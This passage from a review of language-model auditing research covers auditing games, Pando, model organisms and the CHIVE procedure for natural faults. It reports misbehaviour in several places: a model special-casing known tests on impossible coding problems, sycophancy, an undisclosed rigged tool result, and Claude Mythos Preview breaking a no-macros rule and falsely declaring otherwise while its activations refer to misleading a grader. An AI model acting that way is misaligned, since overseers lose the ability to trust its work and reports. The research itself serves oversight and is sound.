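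More often, a tool produced useful evidence and the agent failed anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To separate what a tool revealed from what the agent concluded, they told a language model what the hidden behaviour was and asked it to judge whether individual tool outputs pointed to that behaviour. They then looked in the agent's transcripts for reasons it had failed.

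Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent time on these false leads. Summaries of test conversations helped the agent discover that some models deferred to users who were wrong. It did so in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But with the same summaries, it found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them.

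The hardest step was turning a clue into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected results for the known tests and presenting it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a clue that is easy to recognise if you already know about the cheating. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they saw the spike at age 38 and did not ask what had caused it.

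The comparison between white-box and black-box tools was also slightly uneven. The agent could give the second model a hint about what kind of prompts to write, but it could apply the logit lens, sparse autoencoder and activation oracle only to the same 50 general questions. If none of those questions mentioned Anthropic's researchers, for example, the model's favouritism towards them might leave no trace in the activations. Letting the agent apply the tools to a suspicious conversation would be a fairer test. A more capable agent might also make better use of them, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

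Training an interpretability tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studied a newer tool that describes a model's activations in plain English. The study tested whether the tool could reveal knowledge that a model had not stated, show that a hint had misled the model, and catch a fabrication the model had not disclosed. Scores on all the tests improved early in the tool's training, but some fell as training continued.

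### When asking would have been enough

Black-box tools did so well in these games that a white-box tool's apparent success needs checking. Suppose an investigator reads a model's activations while asking it 50 new questions, and finds the hidden behaviour. She may credit the activations, although the answers alone would have been enough. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando* (2026). They designed a test that controls how much an investigator can learn without looking inside the model.

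They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a planted rule. In one task, the model reads a description of a car and says whether to buy it. The description has ten fields, including brand, colour, price and drivetrain, but the rule uses only one to four of them. A one-field rule might be to buy any car with all-wheel drive. Longer rules are decision trees, in which the answer to one test determines the next. The other two tasks are choosing films and judging whether a request violates a policy.

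The models also differed in what they said about their decisions:

- With no explanation, the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- With a true explanation, it learned to add the real reason, such as "yes, because the car has all-wheel drive".
- With a false explanation, it learned to add a reason from another rule that shared no fields with the real one, such as "yes, because the car is black".

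Unlike the cue in a hint test, the rule was in the model's weights rather than its prompt, so a tool could not succeed by finding it in the text. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of a separate set of inputs. There were 20 models for each combination of task, rule length and type of explanation.

For each model, the investigator received ten randomly chosen descriptions and the model's answers. It sometimes also received the model's stated reasons, or the output of one white-box tool on the same ten descriptions. GPT-5.1 used this information to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other descriptions. Since the investigator always had the same ten answers and the same instructions, any difference in its success should come from the extra information.

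*Accuracy* is the share of the 90 predictions that matched the model's answers. *Field F1* measures whether the investigator named the right fields:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the named fields that are in the real rule and $R$ is the share of the real rule's fields that the investigator named. Suppose the rule uses price and drivetrain, and the investigator names price, colour and year. Then $P$ is 1/3, $R$ is 1/2 and the field F1 is 0.4, or 40%.

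### What the ten answers left out

The table gives both scores, in per cent, averaged over 240 models in each column. "None", "true" and "false" are the types of explanation.

| Information added to the ten answers | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, false | Field F1, none | Field F1, true | Field F1, false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
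| Stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |

The gradient method, which scored pixels in the heat maps, here scores the fields for their influence on the model's preference for yes over no. RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified backward pass to assign relevance to each field. Circuit tracing maps how features in one layer influence features in later layers.

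When the stated reasons were true, reading them worked better than any white-box tool. When the reasons were false or missing, RelP did best, with an uplift of about 4 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never beat the ten answers alone by more than 0.5 points. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2 points at 90% confidence.

False reasons lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, perhaps because the ten answers sometimes contradicted them. They lowered field F1 more, from 64.2% to 56.2%. The investigator could also do better without looking inside the model. A program that tried many decision trees and took a vote among those that fitted the ten answers was 78.5% accurate on models with false explanations, almost the same as RelP, though it had the advantage of knowing that the rules were decision trees.

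RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. For models without explanations, it raised field F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. Knowing the fields isn't enough to know the rule, because a four-field tree contains 15 tests, each of which can have its own threshold. On such rules, RelP identified the fields much better than the ten answers alone did (56.7% against 34.0%), but its accuracy was only slightly higher (60.8% against 57.2%). RelP helped most when few answers were available. With three answers instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for models with no explanation or a false one.

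In the main comparison, the investigators with white-box tools did not see the model's stated reasons. The results therefore do not show whether RelP would add anything to a true explanation or help an investigator recognise a false one.

### Why gradients helped and sparse autoencoders did not

To explain these results, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores for five fields in 80 of the car models. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was scored, what its value was, and whether the model's rule included it. A developer wants scores that depend on the rule. If a tool gives "brand" a high score in every model, including those that ignore it, its scores depend on the field rather than the rule.

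| Tool | Which field | Value of the field | Whether it is in the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features with the largest gradients | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

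The percentages in the second and third columns show how much variation each column explains beyond the columns before it. More than half of the variation in RelP's scores depended on whether the field was in the rule. For the logit lens, nearly half depended on which field it was, and hardly any on whether it was in the rule. Clark and colleagues found the same problem in heat maps, which highlighted a watermark whether or not the network relied on it.

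The difference comes from what each tool measures. A gradient measures how a field affects the answer, so it is close to zero for a field the model ignores. A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations represent. A model that reads about a white BMW will represent both "white" and "BMW" even if its decision depends only on the price. The researchers also used existing autoencoders made for the original Gemma 2, before it had learned any of the rules, so the autoencoders may have had no feature for "meets the rule".

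That also partly explains why sparse autoencoders could help with the AuditBench model that opposed AI regulation. The agent needed a topic to ask about and found one in a feature about AI governance. In Pando, the topic was obvious, and the investigator needed to know what drove the decision. Gradients suit that question because there is a single yes-or-no output to explain. It is less clear which output to explain when a developer suspects something as broad as flattery, and AuditBench did not test gradients.

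Zhong and colleagues also let an AI agent try to improve on these methods. In about 25 hours, it tested 78 variations, including other uses of sparse autoencoders and attention weights. Its best method was 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP, mostly because of better instructions and formatting. The agent found no new source of information inside the models.

Pando uses artificial rules and a small model, and argues that failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for harder ones. Uplift on planted behaviours may not carry over to ordinary models, however. *Would this change your answer?* found no uplift from three white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

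### A limit on the possible gain

Pando also includes a proof of how much a tool could help an ideal investigator, one who makes the best possible use of all the available information:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer to a new input $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the set of answers already seen and $V$ is the model's stated reason. $I$ is the information $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already give. Its unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats.

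If the tool provides 0.02 nats of information, the limit is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. If the stated reason already reveals the whole rule, the tool can add no information, so the limit is zero.

The proof starts from the investigator's best guess. If she thinks the answer is yes with probability $p$, she should guess the more likely answer, and she will be right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. If the tool's output changes her probability to $p'$, her chance of being right can rise by at most $|p' - p|$. By Pinsker's inequality, such a change takes at least $2(p' - p)^2$ nats of information. Averaging over all possible inputs and tool outputs gives the formula.

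Two invented cases show why this is only an upper limit. In both, the tool provides about 0.02 nats:

| Probability of yes without the tool | Probability of yes with the tool | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% or 40%, equally often | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% or 50%, equally often | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, the investigator's accuracy rises by the full 10 points because she can use the tool's output to decide which way to guess. In the second, her accuracy stays the same because the tool changes how sure she is but never gives her a reason to guess no.

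The limit does not apply to real investigators, who are not ideal. A tool that provides no new information can still help them if it makes the existing evidence easier to use. For models without explanations, the program that voted among decision trees was 2.1 points more accurate than GPT-5.1 given the same ten answers. The uplift measured in an auditing game therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool. A more capable investigator might learn more from a sparse autoencoder's clues than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, or might work out the behaviour from the model's answers without them.

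## Planted faults compared with natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but a developer wants to find faults that nobody planted. To apply the results of an auditing game to her own model, she has to reason like this:

1. The tool finds planted faults.
2. Planted faults resemble natural ones.
3. So the tool will find natural faults.

Auditing games test only whether a tool finds planted faults. Their results apply to natural faults only if the two kinds are alike in whatever the tool responds to. Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of conversations about submarines until it keeps bringing them up, and a tool then reports "submarines". The tool may have detected the habit itself, or only the effects of such repetitive training. If it detected only those effects, it could miss the same habit in a model that acquired it from remarks scattered through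 ordinary data.

Results on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of repairs to image classifiers, using counterfactual images gave a large advantage over repairing without explanations on a planted brightness shortcut, but hardly any on the natural defect in the follicle images.

With language models, the doubt is about *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known unwanted behaviour so that they can study that behaviour. The models in AuditBench and Pando are examples.

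### Traces of narrow training

To make a model organism, researchers usually take a finished chat model and fine-tune it on a narrow set of examples that all concern the intended behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models. Some had been trained to treat false facts as true, some to give bad advice, some to conceal a secret word, and one to express a fondness for cats.

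The researchers ran each organism and the model it came from on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h^{\text{organism}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $x_i$ is a piece of text, $N$ is the number of pieces, and $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in the middle layer. They did this for the first five tokens of each text.

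When the researchers translated the differences into tokens, many of the tokens concerned the subject of the training, even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviours. A behaviour confined to its own subject should have left little trace in such texts. For the model trained to express a love of cats, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to this model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

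An investigating agent that had these readings and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the readings gave a nearly complete account for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

A developer looking for a natural fault probably could not rely on such traces. Minder and colleagues found that broad training, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat model, left little or no detectable trace. They suspect the traces come from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can fit them better by representing baking all the time. In support of this, removing the difference from the activations made organisms worse at predicting their own training text, and made two of the three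 models tested better at predicting other text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. One part of unrelated text to ten parts of training text was enough to reduce them significantly, and with equal parts the agents no longer scored well. But one model then learned the false facts less thoroughly, so its traces may have weakened partly because the planted fault was weaker.

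### One behaviour, several ways of training it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms from two small models and gave each organism one of three harmless behaviours: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. To control for the strength of the fault, they adjusted the training until organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

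The researchers trained some organisms on example conversations, some on documents describing the behaviour, and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. In the most realistic version, they worked the behaviour into the preference data from the original chat model's training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. They also made 96 "students" by training a clean model of a different design on conversations written by an organism or by a model with special instructions.

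Even among organisms that showed a behaviour equally often, some were far easier to read than others. The order of the training methods also changed with the behaviour and the original model. These are the average rates at which activation oracles led an investigator to the right behaviour:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Behaviour identified |
| --- | --- |
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
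| Direct training, within the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Student of an organism, all methods | 16.3% |
| Student of an organism trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of an organism trained by DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the training data makes ordinary organisms easy to read. A student is trained instead on its teacher's answers, which show the behaviour in the teacher's usual style.

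Adding unrelated data was a less reliable remedy here than in the earlier study. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the organism harder to read in two cases, made it easier to read in two, and made little difference in the other four.

The researchers took the activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour, so the rates in the table measure how far the behaviour leaks into other subjects. An oracle with a low rate might still detect the submarines while the model was discussing the navy. The researchers also let the tools compare each organism with the original model, which generally gave better results than reading the organism alone. A developer whose model picked up a fault in ordinary training has no otherwise identical copy without the fault to compare it with.

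The organisms were small, with about a billion parameters, and their behaviours were simpler than most faults that worry developers. The study also didn't include a natural fault for comparison, so it cannot show which training method produces faults most like natural ones. It does show that a success rate measured on organisms trained in only one way may mostly reflect the training method.

### Clinical models that keep their abilities

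Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three criteria for a valid organism. It should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. It should keep the original model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation. Its written reasoning and activations should look like the original model's on ordinary prompts.

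The 80 Pando models that were checked reached only 86% of the original model's score for conversation and 47% for natural reasoning. Retraining the models by DPO with the same rules largely repaired the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability, so the damage may partly explain its poor results in Pando. Among 19 model organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens also revealed more about those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

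A developer cannot correct for artificial training by lowering every tool's score by the same amount, because a trace like the cat lover's makes a tool look more capable than it is, while lost abilities can make it look less capable.

Wang and colleagues then made model organisms with a more realistic kind of fault. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, choosing aggressive treatment when the patient was young, or choosing low doses when the patient was Asian. They also trained it on unbiased answers to questions about other patients, so that it would apply the bias only to the intended group.

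To limit the damage, they averaged the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{biased}}$$

A lower $q$ brings the model closer to the original. One model's age bias was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as before averaging, and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. As $q$ fell over the range tested, the model's accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original's.

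An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models, three times each. It saw ten biased answers, then had 15 turns to question the model, and each request for a tool's output took two turns. A language model scored the agent's final description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the planted bias. The tools were steering towards honesty, a sparse autoencoder, and the Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens but accounts for how activations change between layers.

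The agent found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. All three tools helped with racial bias, but steering lowered the score for age bias by 0.21. The researchers planted both biases in the same original model with the same methods. If a tool that helps find one planted bias does not help find another, there is little reason to assume that it will help find natural ones.

More realistic organisms were not consistently harder to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more about models with racial bias if they had kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about models with gender bias if they had kept more conversational ability (−0.40). The criteria can therefore be used to identify a damaged organism, but not to tell whether the damage makes it easier or harder to audit. They also measure how closely an organism resembles the original model, which is only a proxy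 for how closely it resembles a model with a natural bias.

Narrow training does not always leave the traces that Minder and colleagues found. Their method detected almost nothing in the clinical models trained without unrelated data. Adding general conversations to the training data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, for instance by filling it with bullet points. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding them unless there is another reason to.

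### Finding faults that nobody planted

All these studies vary the planted fault. A more direct approach is to collect natural faults and establish their causes, which *Would this change your answer?* does with an automated procedure called CHIVE. It has four steps:

1. A model answers several thousand prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
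2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually trying 10 to 15 edits. The model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate language model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
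4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only well-supported cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain animation code that included a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplied a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounded the result down and added "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 answers in 30 to 1 in 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested rather than on the arithmetic.

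The explanation itself may still be incomplete, so the researchers do not treat it as the truth. They test tools on claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. Gemma made the error in 87% of its original answers, so the thresholds sort some of the agent's edits like this:

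| Edit | Answers with the error | Claim that the edit matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Rename only "min", as "offset" | 7% | True |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | False |

The false claims are hard to dismiss, because each one comes from an edit the agent chose to try. Because there is a gap between the thresholds, chance alone is unlikely to have put a claim in the wrong group.

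CHIVE needs no access to the model's internals, and each investigation costs about $1 to $2. It can expose reasons that a model's own account leaves out. For example, a reasoning model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, and cited its popularity in its reasoning. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

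### Three tools without uplift

The researchers used these claims to test activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in plain English. They chose these tools because all three had done well in auditing games. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious motive to make the tools look bad.

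A language model read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given a tool, it could also request up to five readings of the target model's activations. The table gives its AUROC for telling true claims from false ones on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
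| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers looked for ways in which this result might be an accident of their set-up:

- They varied the number of readings and the amount of text that each covered. For Opus 4.8, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004.
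- They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool.
- They repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3 8B, both with and without written reasoning.
- They restored the claims that they had filtered out because the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not recur.

None of this produced any uplift.

The tools' readings led Opus, the predictor, to reverse its answer on 8–16% of claims, mostly to "this edit will make no difference". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

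In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point concerned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, Opus had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned towards the right answer.

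The readings usually included both the proposed cause and the behaviour, but seldom a link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's readings contained a stated link for only three of 479 true claims. They contained weaker hints more often, but these added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

The researchers suggest that this is why the same tools succeed on model organisms. When a model keeps the word "moon" secret, its activations contain an idea that is not in the prompt, and an investigator can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of Gemma's error was in the prompt, so a predictor who found "max" in the activations could not tell from that alone that the name had caused the error.

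That explanation is plausible, but the study changed the type of question as well as the type of fault. In most auditing games, the investigator looks for an unknown behaviour, whereas here the predictor knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. Pando set a similar task with planted rules, and sparse autoencoders did not help there either, so the type of question may matter as much as whether the fault is natural. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the predictor judge the same kind of claim about model organisms, with the same tools.

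### Models that predict themselves

The experiments can also provide training data. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B on roughly 40,000 claims each to predict from one of their own answers whether a given edit would have changed their behaviour. On new claims, both models improved greatly and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC, including on simulated conversations of a kind they had not trained on.

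The training also carried over to hints, which the claims had not covered, whereas Hase and Potts had seen no transfer between hints and other questions. When users gave their own opinion on a moral question, the untrained Qwen3 8B always said that the opinion had influenced its answer, whether or not it had. After training, it recognised 82% of the influenced answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still seldom said yes, recognising only 11% of the influenced answers.

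When Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on claims about both models, each could predict the other's behaviour as well as the other could predict its own, so the models had not necessarily learned to observe their own workings. Training on full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weaker models predict the answers, but misled stronger ones with specific predictions that were often wrong.

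### Whether the test was fair to the tools

A defender of the tools could object that the predictor was allowed only to read activations, not to change them and watch what happens, as in steering. The researchers excluded such changes because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Their result therefore does not apply to steering, or to gradients, which they did not test and which did best in Pando.

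Some of the outcomes may also have been impossible to predict, which would leave the tools little to add. But the two trained Qwen models slightly outperformed Opus on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033, so there was at least some room for improvement on those claims.

A more basic objection is that nobody needs a tool for these questions, because anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and count the errors. The researchers accept this, but reply that a tool should be tested on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it where no such experiment exists. One example is whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

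How much the result bears on that case depends on the question. There is some evidence that natural-language autoencoders can show whether the model suspected a test, which is a question about what its activations represent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the descriptions mentioned a test more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers had made the evaluations more realistic. Whether the suspicion *caused* the good behaviour is a causal question, and the tools did not help with causal questions even when the answer was in the prompt.

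### Suggesting causes and testing them

Many researchers prefer to defend a tool on the grounds that it can suggest a cause, which the developer then tests by other means. A tool could be useful for this even if it often misled someone using it to make predictions, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time needed to reject it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using natural-language autoencoders in this way. The tool consists of two language models. One writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

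$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important makes the error larger. But nothing in the formula requires every statement in $z$ to be true, and the descriptions contain many false details. General themes are more reliable, especially those that recur over several tokens.

On a model organism, agents with this tool found the source of the planted fault more often than agents without it. The evidence on faults that nobody planted consists mainly of case studies, and *Would this change your answer?* examines four of them:

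- **Language switching.** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions showed a preoccupation with Russian even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found English translations of prompts paired with answers in the original language.
- **Misreported tool result.** Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a program that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question, and circuit tracing supported this.
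- **Planning in poetry.** At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme for the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, turned it back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.
- **Answer thrashing.** A model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning had reached the right one. It had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training.

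The researchers tested whether these causes could be guessed without the tool. For each behaviour, they gave two older Claude models a description that left out the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. The table shows how often the cause was the first guess and how often it was among the first three.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first | Opus 4.5, first three |
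| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language switching | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In all four cases, a developer could have got the right suggestion by describing the problem to a language model. The researchers expect this to be typical and conclude that the harder task is working out which of several plausible causes is correct.

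The comparison probably makes the guessers look somewhat better than they are. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced what they included. The poetry case is not a fault, and it repeats an earlier finding about another Claude model, so the guessers' training data may have included it.

Listing the right cause is also only part of a diagnosis. For the language switching, Opus 4.5 ranked the true cause first in only 3 of 10 attempts, and confirming it required finding the faulty examples in the training data. A tool that moved the right cause up the list could save days of searching. The case studies cannot show how often the descriptions do this, because nobody investigated the same faults without them. They also don't show how many wrong causes a developer would have to pursue, because they cover only four successes.

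A tool may also help auditors find behaviour that needs explaining. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke an instruction not to use macros, then set a variable declaring that it had used none. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. *Would this change your answer?* points out that auditors already suspect models of reasoning about their graders, so the tool did not supply a new idea. But it could still help an auditor with a million transcripts choose which ones to read. Researchers could test this by giving auditors equal numbers of transcripts chosen by the tool, by a language model that sees only the text, and at random, then counting the genuine faults found in each group.
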